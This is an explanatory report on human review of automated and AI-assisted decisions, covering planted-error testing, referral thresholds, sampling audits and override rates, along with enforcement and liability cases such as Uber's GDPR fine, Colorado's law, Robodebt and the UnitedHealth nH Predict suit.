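An organisation can measure *d* directly by mixing in outputs it knows are wrong and counting how many its reviewers catch. Airport-style X-ray screening software does this by inserting fictional threats into images at unpredictable moments, and it shows the operator at once whether they caught or missed one. The EDPS (2025) recommends the technique to keep people alert when real failures are rare, but gives no figures on how much it helps.

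In a benefits office, a planted error might be a claim refused for a missing payslip that is in the file. The software must withdraw the case before it affects a real claimant. If a team catches 35 of 50 planted errors, its catch rate is 70 percent, though with so few cases the true rate could be from about 56 to 81 percent. The office should also include outputs it knows are right, because a reviewer who rejects everything would catch every planted error.

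Staff who plant errors to test reviewers tend to use mistakes they have already seen, so reviewers may do well on the test and still miss a new kind of failure. If the office plants far more errors than the system makes, reviewers may also become too suspicious and overturn more correct outputs.

Believing that errors are rare can make reviewers check less carefully. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested this on an AI reviewer that checked drafts by looking up individual facts. When 30 percent of drafts were wrong but the researchers told the reviewer that only 3 percent were, it made about seven fewer lookups per draft. People may not behave the same way, but an employer that repeats a vendor's optimistic accuracy figure to its staff risks making them less careful.

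### Smaller caseloads

The case for limiting workloads is mostly indirect. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, the AI's estimate influenced the pathologists more when they were under time pressure. That suggests a cap on cases would help, but the experiment did not test one. The EDPS checklist also includes rotation between tasks and breaks after high-stakes or distressing decisions.

Caps are expensive because they require more staff. In the earlier example, three reviewers had two minutes for each of their 540 daily cases. Spending five minutes on each would take seven or eight reviewers. Without more staff, a cap creates a queue, and a claimant who waits six weeks for careful review may be worse off than one who gets a quick decision and an appeal.

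A short check can still catch errors. In *Counting the Bandages*, an AI reviewer caught 32 percent of faulty drafts with one lookup, 48 percent with three and all of them with nine. The first lookup was the most useful because the reviewer tended to choose the most suspicious line. Human reviewers may not choose as well, and this would need testing, but an office that cannot do full reviews could at least tell reviewers what to check first.

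### A second reviewer

Two people can review a case in sequence or separately. In sequence, the second person sees what the first decided and may simply defer to it. If they work separately, the organisation gets two independent opinions but needs a way to settle disagreements.

In one arrangement, a person and the AI decide independently. Their answer stands if they agree, and otherwise a second person breaks the tie. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) compared this with the usual arrangement, in which a person sees the AI's advice before deciding. It used ten existing datasets on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting fake videos. The tie-break method was more accurate in all ten, by 4.45 percentage points overall.

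But when the AI was wrong, the tie-break method was right about 12 percentage points less often than people who received the AI's advice. It was still more accurate overall because the AI was right 77 percent of the time, and tie-breakers accepted its correct answers much more readily. An organisation that wants the fewest errors overall might choose this method, but it might not suit one that has promised to protect claimants from the AI's errors.

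If people and the AI make unrelated mistakes, the method works like a majority vote among three. If the people are right 80 percent of the time, it is more accurate than the AI alone as long as the AI is right less than about 94 percent of the time. Above that, the two people outvote a correct AI more often than they correct a wrong one. Real mistakes are often related, which makes the method less useful, because nobody looks again when a person and the AI make the same mistake. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening* points out that, for eye scans, a tie-breaker can correct an AI error only if the human readers do not share it.

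The method needed a tie-breaker in roughly a fifth to a half of cases, depending on the task. Berger and colleagues also calculated their results by combining answers that people had already given alone. People who know they are settling a dispute with a machine might decide differently.

Many European breast screening programmes have two radiologists read every scan. In the Swedish ScreenTrustCAD trial, replacing one of them with AI found about as many cancers. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* reports that the change also produced 38 percent more disputed scans that needed a further decision. In that paper's own study, when the first opinion was wrong, the second reader had about twice the odds of reaching the right decision if that opinion came from AI rather than a colleague. Final accuracy was still lower with the AI, at 80.8 percent against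 85 percent, because the AI raised too many false alarms.

### Random samples

In a sample audit, a person who has seen neither the AI output nor the original decision decides each sampled case again from the documents. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) gives 10 percent as an example of a sampling rate and wants samples to include both positive and negative outcomes. Appeals reveal some wrongful refusals, but hardly anyone appeals against a benefit or loan they should not have received.

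The sample must also include cases that the system did not flag. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated reviews of payments under SNAP, the US food aid programme. When the AI flagged 60 percent of the errors it could detect, reviewing only flagged cases brought 17 jurisdictions to the target, and adding ordinary review of other cases raised that number to 25. Even when the AI flagged every error it could detect, adding ordinary review raised the number from 21 to 27, because the AI could not detect some kinds of error.

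If an auditor checks 300 random cases and finds no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1 percent, or 1,000 wrong decisions in 100,000.

### What an override rate can show

Organisations like to report how often reviewers override the system because the figure is easy to collect. It equals *ed* + (1 − *e*)*f*, where *e* is the system's error rate, so very different situations can produce the same number:

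| System and reviewer | Override rate | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong in 0.5% of cases; the reviewer accepts everything | 0% | 0.5% |
| Wrong in 20% of cases; the reviewer accepts everything | 0% | 20% |
| Wrong in 35% of cases; the reviewer corrects 90% of wrong outputs and overturns 1% of right ones | 32% | 4% |
| Wrong in 2% of cases; the reviewer corrects 50% of wrong outputs and overturns 32% of right ones | 32% | 32% |

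A regulator who sees only the override rate cannot distinguish the two reviewers who each override the AI 32 percent of the time, even though one corrects a bad system and the other makes a good one worse. In the data that Berger and colleagues analysed, people were often stubborn. When they disagreed with the AI's advice, they kept their own answer 80 percent of the time if the AI was wrong, but also 66 percent of the time if it was right. Since the AI was right in most disagreements, more than half of the answers they kept were wrong.

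A reviewer's override rate is more informative when compared with the system's measured error rate. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), on AI in software development, argues that someone who never overrides a machine with a known error rate above zero is not reviewing, but this is too strict when the reviewer has seen few cases. If a system is wrong 1 percent of the time, a reviewer with 20 cases has about an 82 percent chance of seeing no errors. With 500 cases and an error rate of 2 percent, a reviewer should see about ten errors, and zero overrides would be hard to excuse.

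Changes in override rates and differences between reviewers can also be worth investigating. If reviewers get cases at random and one overrides 12 percent while the rest override 3 percent, someone should reread that reviewer's cases. Green suggests checking overrides for racial disparities. Setting a target for the override rate would be a mistake, because reviewers could meet it by overturning whichever outputs they found easiest to dispute.

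### Referring only the doubtful cases

Reviewers have more time per case if they see fewer cases. Under selective referral, a person decides only the cases where the system's confidence is low, and the system's output stands in the rest. The organisation needs a confidence threshold for referral, which it can work out by comparing costs.

Let *p* be the probability that the output is right, *C* the cost of an error, *r* the cost of a review and *h* the share of referred cases that are still wrong after review. Letting the output stand has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*C*. Referring the case costs *r*, plus *hC* for the errors that remain. The organisation should therefore refer the case when:

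(1 − *p*)*C* > *r* + *hC*

Dividing by *C* shows that the chance of error, 1 − *p*, must exceed *r*/*C* + *h*. If an error costs 1,000, a review costs 20 and reviewers are wrong 5 percent of the time, the threshold is 2 + 5 = 7 percent. The table shows how the threshold changes.

| Cost of an error | Cost of a review | Reviewers' error rate | Refer when the chance of error exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
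| 1,000 | 20 | 5% | 7% |
| 100 | 20 | 5% | 25% |
| 100,000 | 20 | 5% | 5.02% |
| 1,000 | 20 | 15% | 17% |

Higher stakes lower the chance of error at which an output should be referred to a reviewer, but never below the reviewers' error rate. If an output has a 3 percent chance of being wrong and reviewers are wrong 5 percent of the time, referring it makes an error more likely, however much is at stake. An organisation that makes very serious decisions gains more from better reviewers than from sending them more cases. It also has to measure the reviewers' error rate on doubtful cases, since reviewers who are wrong 5 percent of the time in general may be wrong 15 percent of the time on those.

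The cost of an error, *C*, can differ between outcomes. If wrongly refusing a benefit costs 1,000 and wrongly granting it costs 100, the office should refer refusals for review when the chance of error is above 7 percent, and approvals only when it is above 25 percent. *C* includes only what the organisation chooses to count, and the rule gives no weight to a claimant's wish to be heard. The rule also does not make automation lawful where Article 22 of the GDPR forbids it.

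*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) tested selective referral in an online experiment where people judged whether statements were true. The best policy automated the cases in which the AI was confident and sent the rest to people. Showing those people the AI's prediction added almost nothing, so an organisation could avoid automation bias by hiding the prediction, with little loss of accuracy. The experiment used GPT-4o, a leading model in mid-2024. The paper estimated that with GPT-5.6 Sol instead, the best policy would still send some cases to people but would be barely more accurate than full automation.

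Sweden's MASAI trial used a more cautious version on 105,915 women. The AI sent low- and intermediate-risk breast scans to one radiologist and high-risk scans to two, so a person still read every scan (*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*). *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that this approach found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard double reading, and cut radiologists' reading by 44.2 percent. The radiologists also saw the AI's analysis, so the trial cannot show how much of the gain came from assigning readers by risk.

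### When the system is confidently wrong

The rule works only if *p* is calibrated, meaning that outputs with a stated probability of 90 percent are right about 90 percent of the time. Overall accuracy does not guarantee this. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 points. To reach the same reliability, people had to review 39.2 percent of the first system's work and 29.6 percent of the second's. The second system presumably signalled better which answers were doubtful.

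Suppose a benefits system rates its decisions on 9,000 claims as 99 percent likely to be right. No one reviews them, because the 1 percent chance of error is well below the 7 percent threshold for review. The 99 percent figure is accurate for 8,700 of the claims, of which 87 are decided wrongly. The other 300 claimants have two jobs, which the system misreads, and it decides 270 of their claims wrongly. Improving the reviewers or lowering the threshold to 2 percent would not help any of these people, because the system's estimate of 1 percent would still keep their claims from being reviewed.

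A random sample would expose the problem. If auditors checked 500 of the 9,000 claims, they would expect about 5 errors based on the stated confidence, but they would find about 20, about 15 of them involving people with two jobs. At 20 per review, the sample costs 10,000, while the 270 errors cost 270,000. The auditors also have to look at what the errors have in common. The error rate across all 9,000 claims is 4 percent, which is below the threshold, so an office that looked only at that rate would leave the system unchanged.

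Sampling has to continue after launch, because model drift can make a well-calibrated system overconfident. Sampling also provides the human judgements needed to set *p*. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) derives the minimum amount of expert evaluation that safe automation requires, so selective referral reduces human work but cannot eliminate it.

### Green's institutional oversight

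Green doubts that better design can fully fix human oversight. He argues that even a perfect reviewer would not make an unjust system just, and might make the system harder to oppose. He proposes a two-stage process in which government agencies would have to justify a high-stakes algorithm before adopting it.

In the first, the agency writes a report, which must show that the use does not cross a "red line". Green would ban police face recognition, for example, however accurate it became. The agency then considers how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. If the decision needs little discretion and the algorithm has passed rigorous and open tests, the agency can rely mostly on the algorithm, and too much human involvement may make results worse. If the decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy, people should decide alone. In mixed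 cases, people should decide alone unless research shows that the algorithm helps them.

Green would presume that human oversight does not work until the agency shows that it does. The agency would also have to test its proposed oversight, first with members of the public in a lab and then with the staff who would do the job. After adoption, it would have to keep monitoring how staff use the algorithm.

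In the second stage, the agency publishes the report and cannot use the algorithm until the public or an elected body approves it. Green's model for cities is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires departments to get the city council's approval for surveillance technology. State and federal agencies could publish a proposal, take comments and explain their responses, as they already do for new regulations.

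One objection to such testing is its cost, and a small agency may have no one who can run an experiment. Green would apply the process only to high-stakes uses, though, and early tests can be cheap. Paying 200 online participants $15 each costs $3,000. Tests with trained staff cost more, but wrong decisions can also be expensive. Michigan's false fraud findings led to a $20 million settlement.

Delay is a more serious problem, because the existing process also harms people. If officials wrongly refuse 500 claims a month and an algorithm would halve that, each month of hearings leads to 250 wrongful refusals that the algorithm would have prevented. Green's presumption favours the existing process, which doesn't have to pass the same test. He would probably answer that nobody knows the algorithm would halve the errors until someone has tested it with the people who will use it. An agency could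 save time by testing the algorithm on old cases during the public review, or by starting with full review and loosening it in stages, as Utah does.

Councillors and members of the public can get expert help to judge an algorithm, if the agency allows it. When England's exam regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to set grades in 2020, about 40 percent of students got lower grades than their teachers had predicted. The Royal Statistical Society had offered to help review the algorithm, but the EDPS reports that Ofqual responded with non-disclosure agreements and limited engagement. The regulator's external advisory group had no power to change how Ofqual used the algorithm. Some questions need no statistical expertise, such as how many missed frauds are worth accepting to avoid one false accusation.

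Public approval may still protect unpopular groups poorly. Voters who distrust benefit claimants could approve a harsh fraud detector after a full and open debate, and Green calls robust public participation an open challenge. His proposal also covers only government. A private lender or employer doesn't answer to a council, so a regulator would have to demand the same evidence on behalf of its customers and staff.

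## How the rules are enforced and who answers when review fails

An organisation that unlawfully lets software make decisions may face action by a regulator, a court review if the decision is a government one, a public inquiry or a lawsuit from the people affected. The largest GDPR fine so far for automated decisions was against Uber, over decisions in which the regulator found no human involvement. Poor review is harder to prove than a complete lack of review, and it raises the question of whether the person who signed off on the decision should take the blame.

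### Uber's €825 million fine

In 2020 a French human rights group, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, complained to CNIL, France's data protection authority, on behalf of Uber drivers, eventually representing 171 of them. Under the GDPR, the authority where a company is based leads the investigation. CNIL therefore passed the case to the Dutch authority, because Uber has its European headquarters in Amsterdam.

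The Dutch authority examined events between 2018 and 2022. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, Uber's software temporarily deactivated the accounts of drivers who were flagged for suspected fraud or whose customer ratings were too low. The suspected fraud included taking detours to raise the fare and accepting trips without intending to complete them. If a driver's ratings stayed low, the deactivation became permanent.

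The authority found that Uber had broken the prohibition in Article 22 of the GDPR and had not told drivers enough about the automated decisions. It announced a fine of €824,990,000 on 21 August 2026. Only Meta has received a larger GDPR fine, €1.2 billion in 2023 for sending data to the United States. The drivers' complaint had already led to two other fines against Uber. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) lists these as €10 million for failing to inform drivers and €290 million for transferring their data outside the EU.

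The GDPR caps fines for this kind of breach at 4 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover. Rijo (2026), in *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*, puts Uber's 2025 turnover at about €44.5 billion, so the authority could have imposed up to about €1.78 billion. The €825 million fine was 46 percent of that maximum. Uber's growth since 2022 raised the cap, even though the violations had ended by then.

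Uber has appealed, and no court has yet given a final ruling. Sterling reports in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* that the company says its policies include human review and a chance to dispute suspensions. Uber says suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, and denies that it ever automated a permanent deactivation. It also calls the fine disproportionate because it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021.

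The fine looks extreme at about €6.5 million for each of the 126 drivers, but that figure leaves out the other years and everyone whom the software suspended for suspected fraud. The authority also based the fine on turnover, because a penalty based only on the drivers' lost income might cost a large company less than employing reviewers. At €20 per review, €825 million would pay for about 41 million reviews, so Uber could have afforded to have someone review each case.

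A chance to dispute a suspension is a weaker defence, because the driver has already lost income by the time anyone reviews it. The authority's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said the decisions "should have been looked at first by a human being". An appeal process could still matter if Uber showed that one of the exceptions in Article 22 applied, because it would then have to offer human intervention.

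### What the fine leaves open

CNIL explains that the Dutch authority treated the deactivations as automated because of "the complete absence of human intervention". The authority therefore did not have to decide how much review would have been enough, such as whether an employee clicking "confirm" after two seconds would count. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal did judge weak review in the drivers' own case against Uber in 2023, but on different evidence.

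If the Dutch courts accept on appeal Uber's claim that people reviewed permanent deactivations, they will have to consider what those people did. They may also have to decide how long a suspension must last before it significantly affects a driver. Uber describes the suspensions as "brief", which could mean that a driver loses an hour's work or a week's income.

Investigators can more easily prove that nobody reviewed a decision than that somebody reviewed it badly. The design of a system may show that a flag closes an account without anyone reviewing it. To prove that a review was only a formality, an investigator has to find out what employees read, how long they had and whether they could disagree. Regulators with limited staff may therefore prefer the simpler cases, and companies that add a reviewer who approves everything would then face little risk of enforcement.

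A fine also does not compensate anyone. PersonalData.io, a Swiss group that helped the drivers obtain their data, is preparing a class action to seek compensation. The drivers first complained in 2020, so if they are compensated, some will have waited more than six years.

### Colorado's single enforcer

In the EU, people can complain to a regulator and also sue. Under Colorado's SB 26-189, only the attorney general can enforce the duties to give notice and offer human review. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* gives the maximum penalty as $20,000 per violation, compared with $500 under California's SB 947. If an employer ignores an applicant's request for review, the applicant can complain to the attorney general but cannot sue under the Act. Someone who suspects unlawful discrimination can still sue under existing discrimination law.

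Until 2030, the attorney general must first give the organisation 60 days' notice and a chance to cure the violation. Lathrop GPM notes an exception for knowing or repeated violations. A company can easily cure a missing notice by sending it, but a human review may cure the violation even when it comes too late to change the outcome. For example, an employer rejects an applicant in February and ignores her request for a human review. The attorney general gives notice in April, and in June the employer reviews the application and finds that she was qualified, but it has already hired someone else.

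The attorney general has also said that early enforcement will focus on "egregious and intentional violations". Crenshaw, for the US Chamber of Commerce, objected that this promise does not bind later decisions and gives businesses nothing definite to plan around. The promise should also worry people who want human review, because token review is often neither egregious nor intentional. It may happen because a manager gives recruiters too many files to review properly.

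For now, the attorney general cannot enforce the Act. In April 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued to block Colorado's earlier AI law, which would have required developers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill* (2026) reports that the company raised six constitutional claims, mainly over free speech and equal protection. The US government joined the case on xAI's side.

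The attorney general, Phil Weiser, agreed to a pause while legislators rewrote the law. The US District Court for the District of Colorado's *Minute Order* (2026), issued on 27 April, bars him from starting enforcement or an investigation until the court has ruled on a request by xAI for a preliminary injunction, which would block the law while the case continues. xAI has 28 days to make that request after the state adopts its final rules. The order also covers any replacement law from the same legislative session, including SB 26-189.

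The pause covers violations that happen up to 14 days after the court's ruling, and the order prevents the attorney general from pursuing them even after the pause ends. If the court ruled on 1 March 2027, for example, the attorney general could not use a later action to pursue an employer that ignored a request for review on 10 March. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so for some time nobody will be able to enforce Coloradans' right to human review.

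xAI's original complaint was mostly about what the earlier law demanded of developers. It had little to do with whether a landlord or employer should offer a human review. Because the pause covers the whole replacement Act, a dispute about one part of the old law has also suspended enforcement of the review right. The company may have to rewrite its claims, since the new law no longer imposes the same duty of care.

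### What a British official should have asked

People in the UK can ask a court to review a public authority's decision, even if an official took a meaningful part in it. Samiul Huq proposes that the court apply the duty to make reasonable inquiries, set out in the 1976 *Tameside* case, to what the official knew about the AI system.

Later cases show how hard it would be to win on that argument. In *Plantagenet Alliance*, a 2014 dispute over where to rebury King Richard III, the High Court said that the authority itself decides which inquiries to make. A claimant must show that the missing information was so important that the decision was irrational without it, not just that another inquiry would have been sensible.

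Suppose a council uses a tool to estimate which children are at risk of neglect, and a social worker relies heavily on a high score. If the council had read the supplier's test results and asked whether they applied to local families, a court would probably not require it to run its own trial. If nobody had asked whether the supplier had ever tested the tool on children, a claimant challenging the decision would have a much stronger case. Browne Jacobson's *AI in local decision making* warns that councils may struggle to defend decisions when they cannot explain the source or quality of key data.

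The duty also grows with the official's discretion. Huq cites *Balajigari*, a 2019 case in which the Court of Appeal said that an authority with wide discretion has a greater need for relevant information. The case concerned migrants whose visa applications and tax returns gave different income figures. The Home Office had treated the differences as dishonesty, much as Michigan's software treated mismatched pay figures as fraud. No AI was involved, but an official who receives a fraud score may make the same mistake.

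The argument has practical limits. Claimants normally have at most three months to start a judicial review, and they may not know that an official used AI. If they win, the court will usually cancel the decision and tell the council to decide again. The council could then make proper inquiries, conclude that its tool is reliable and make the same decision. Still, one successful case could lead other councils to ask suppliers for test results before they buy.

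### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows what a public inquiry can uncover after individual complaints have failed to stop a system. The scheme used simple arithmetic, not AI. From 2015, the government took people's annual income from tax records, averaged it over 26 fortnights and compared the average with the income they had reported while on benefits. If the average was higher, the government asked them to explain the difference or repay a supposed debt.

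The method failed for anyone with uneven earnings. Someone who earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year and nothing in the second would have an average income of A$1,000 a fortnight. If they claimed benefits in the second half and correctly reported no income, the comparison would suggest A$1,000 of undeclared income for each of those fortnights. A person who looked at their payslips could have seen the problem at once.

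Some claimants won appeals in a tribunal, but the government did not challenge those decisions in the higher courts, so they set no binding precedent and the scheme continued. In November 2019 the government conceded in the Federal Court that a debt against one claimant, Deanna Amato, was unlawful. Other claimants had started a class action shortly before, *Prygodicz v Commonwealth*. In the 2021 judgment, Justice Bernard Murphy recorded that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. The government agreed to repay what it had collected, cancel the remaining debts and pay another A$112 million, including legal costs.

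A royal commission then investigated how the scheme had come about. Its 2023 report called Robodebt "neither fair nor legal" and showed that government lawyers had warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging income this way did not comply with the law. Claimants could hardly have learned of that advice from their debt notices. The evidence helped lawyers reopen the class action, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation.

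The inquiry also moved attention from the staff who processed debts to the people who had designed and defended the scheme. In 2024 the Australian Public Service Commission found that 12 current and former officials, including two former department heads, had broken the public service's code of conduct 97 times. Blaming them was more appropriate than disciplining a clerk who had missed a wrongful notice, because they had more control over the scheme. But the findings came nine years after the scheme began, and governments usually hold such inquiries only after a scandal, so inquiries cannot be the normal way to enforce human review.

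### Lawsuits over insurance denials

Patients in the United States have sued insurers several times over denials that involved software. The claim against Cigna concerns doctors who signed denials in bulk. Families of elderly patients filed *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group* in Minnesota in November 2023. That case concerns a prediction that may have pushed employees towards one answer.

nH Predict is a tool that estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital by comparing them with past patients. Gene Lokken was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle. According to a complaint against UnitedHealth, the insurer stopped paying for his nursing home too soon, and his family had to pay more than $12,000 a month. The complaint also alleges that managers wanted employees to keep patients' stays within 1 percent of the tool's prediction. UnitedHealth replied that the tool is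 only a guide and that medical staff make coverage decisions under Medicare's rules.

If the alleged target existed, an employee who carefully examined a patient's condition would still have had little freedom to act on the findings. A 1 percent margin on a predicted stay of 20 days allows a difference of less than five hours. A doctor's signature would then show who approved the denial but not who or what had determined the length of stay.

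The complaint also alleges that patients won more than 90 percent of appeals against the denials, but that only about 0.2 percent of policyholders appealed. This does not show that the tool was wrong 90 percent of the time, because so few denials were tested. At those rates, 100,000 denials would lead to 200 appeals and 180 reversals, and the other 99,800 would never be tested on appeal. People with strong cases may also be more likely to appeal. Nor does the low appeal rate show that the remaining patients were satisfied, since some were very ill and may have been unable to appeal.

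In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them, but allowed those for breach of contract and bad faith to continue. The insurer's plan documents said that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. A court could examine whether the company kept that promise and would not have to decide which care Medicare should cover. The ruling did not establish that the company had broken the contract.

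This route depends on the wording of a promise, so an insurer could avoid it by promising less in next year's documents, unless a statute such as California's SB 1120 requires a clinician anyway. Its main advantage is that American courts can order a company to hand over internal records. The patients could learn from those records whether the target existed and how often employees departed from the prediction, information they would not find in a denial letter.

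### The moral crumple zone

When review fails, the person who signed off on the decision is the easiest to blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named this problem in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that a human operator can similarly absorb the blame for an automated system's failure, which protects the system and its makers.

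One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light in the control room suggested that the valve had closed, but it only showed that the system had sent the signal to close it. The operators made the situation worse by acting on what they thought was happening, and early accounts blamed them heavily. They controlled the equipment, but it gave them false information.

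A later case shows that the operator may also deserve some blame. In March 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Arizona. Prosecutors declined to charge the company. Police believed the safety driver had been watching a television programme on her phone, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. Federal investigators criticised her inattention, Uber's poor safety procedures and its weak supervision of drivers. She failed to do her job, but the company had given her monotonous work that people do badly, and punishing only her did not change that work.

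Ben Wagner's *Liable, but Not in Control?* (2019) describes such jobs as part of "quasi-automation", a process in which a person formally decides but in practice only rubber-stamps a machine's output. His examples include moderators of Facebook posts and border police who check the results of automated searches of passenger data. Wagner judges whether a person's role is real by their time, qualifications, information, support and authority, much as European regulators later did.

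Quasi-automation describes how a decision is made, while a moral crumple zone concerns who is blamed afterwards. An insurer's doctor who signs 50 denials in ten seconds is working in a quasi-automated process, even if every denial is correct and nobody complains. The doctor becomes a moral crumple zone if patients suffer and the insurer, which set the pace, blames the doctor for not noticing the problem.

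### Tying fault to control

Silva Urdaneta proposes a way for civil courts to avoid this result. Legal Theory Blog's *Silva Urdaneta on Effective Human Oversight and Fault-Based Civil Liability* (2026) reproduces her summary of the proposal, which compares Spanish and French law. A court would ask whether the reviewer had real capacity to control the process and whether they used it. The table applies her four conditions for that capacity to the insurer's doctor and to the recruiter who has 20 minutes per application but may not accept anyone who scored below 85.

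| Condition | Doctor signing denials in bulk | Recruiter bound by a cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Access to relevant information | The medical file exists, but the process leaves no time to open it | Yes |
| Functional understanding of the system | Probably, since it matches codes against a list | Depends on training |
| A real possibility of contradicting the output | Hardly any at that speed | No |
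| Effective power to intervene | On paper | No |

Neither the recruiter nor the doctor has much control. The recruiter cannot accept the applicant without breaking the employer's rule, but the doctor could refuse to sign, report the practice or open a few files. The doctor also has professional duties to patients that a recruiter does not have to applicants. A court might therefore find some fault in the doctor but none in the recruiter. Excusing everyone who works under pressure would also remove one reason for professionals to object to a bad process.

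A reviewer's lack of control would not automatically make the employer or the software's supplier liable. The court would ask who controlled the relevant conditions. If the employer set the cut-off at 85, it controlled the result. If the supplier's software hid the reasons for a score that the recruiter was free to reject, the supplier might share the fault. Silva Urdaneta would let courts use Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act as a guide to what careful providers and deployers should do, but breaking those articles would not by itself establish liability.

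The injured person also has to prove that better review would have made a difference. Suppose an agency wrongly refuses a payment of €10,000 after a token review, and a proper review would have had a 30 percent chance of catching the mistake. If the claimant must show that proper review would probably have changed the result, a claim based on the poor review fails because 30 percent is too low. Under the French doctrine of loss of chance, the court can award €3,000 for the lost opportunity.

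The second approach seems fairer here, because reviewers often miss errors even under good conditions. An all-or-nothing rule would excuse careless review wherever careful review succeeds less than half the time. But the second approach requires the court to estimate the chance that careful review would have caught the error, and the organisation's ordinary catch rate may not provide that estimate. If its overworked reviewers catch 10 percent of planted errors, that rate doesn't show how many a reviewer with enough time would have caught.

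A claimant would usually sue the employer, which can pay and is often liable for its employees' mistakes. The reviewer may still lose their job or professional licence. Suppliers can use contracts to shift the cost to their customers. The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights found that developers have "far too much freedom" to do this, although the organisations that deploy their systems may be less able to find or prevent faults. Holland & Knight (2026) reports that Colorado's new law voids contract clauses that make someone else pay for a party's own discriminatory use of the technology. A supplier therefore cannot pass on the cost of its own discrimination, but the parties may still dispute whose conduct caused it.

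### What the records can prove

All of these routes depend on evidence of what the reviewer did. Suppose a rejected applicant says nobody read her application, and the employer says a recruiter studied it carefully. Eighteen months later, the recruiter cannot remember one file among thousands. If the only record is the recruiter's name beside the word "rejected", neither side can prove what happened.

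A useful record would show:

- when the reviewer opened and closed the case;
- which documents they opened;
- when they saw the AI output, and what it was at that time;
- whether their decision departed from it, and why.

A log entry showing that the recruiter had the application open for 41 seconds but did not open the attached CV would support the applicant, while a note from the same day that the applicant lacked a required licence would support the employer. A note written after the applicant complained would be much weaker evidence, because the employer's lawyers would by then know what the note needed to contain.

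Without such records, the result may depend on who has the burden of proof. In Amsterdam, Uber lost partly because it could not show that its employees were qualified, and under Colorado's presumption the employer must also supply the evidence. In a British judicial review, the claimant normally has to show that the authority's inquiries were inadequate. When the burden is on the claimant, an organisation can benefit from keeping no records.

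The laws do not ensure that companies keep useful records. ArentFox Schiff reports that Colorado requires developers and deployers to keep compliance records for at least three years. A deployer might comply by keeping training certificates and copies of its notices, which do not show how it reviewed a particular case. Three years may also be too short. The Uber decision came eight years after the first events it covered. A company that deleted its records after three years would have had none from 2018 by the end of 2021, unless the drivers' complaint had required it to keep them.

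Once its high-risk rules apply, the AI Act will require deployers to keep a system's automatic logs for at least six months. These logs record what the system did and may not show what the reviewer did. For remote biometric identification, they must identify the two people who verified each match. A court would then know whom to question about a false match, but not how long they spent comparing the pictures.

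Detailed logs can also put the blame back on the reviewer. A log showing that a recruiter spent 41 seconds on an application might look damning to a court that doesn't also see that the recruiter had 540 applications that day and a message from a manager complaining about delays. Silva Urdaneta treats traceability as a source of evidence rather than a form of control, since recording reviewers' work gives them no extra time or authority. An organisation should therefore keep records of the workloads, targets and instructions it gave reviewers for as long as it keeps the logs of their work.
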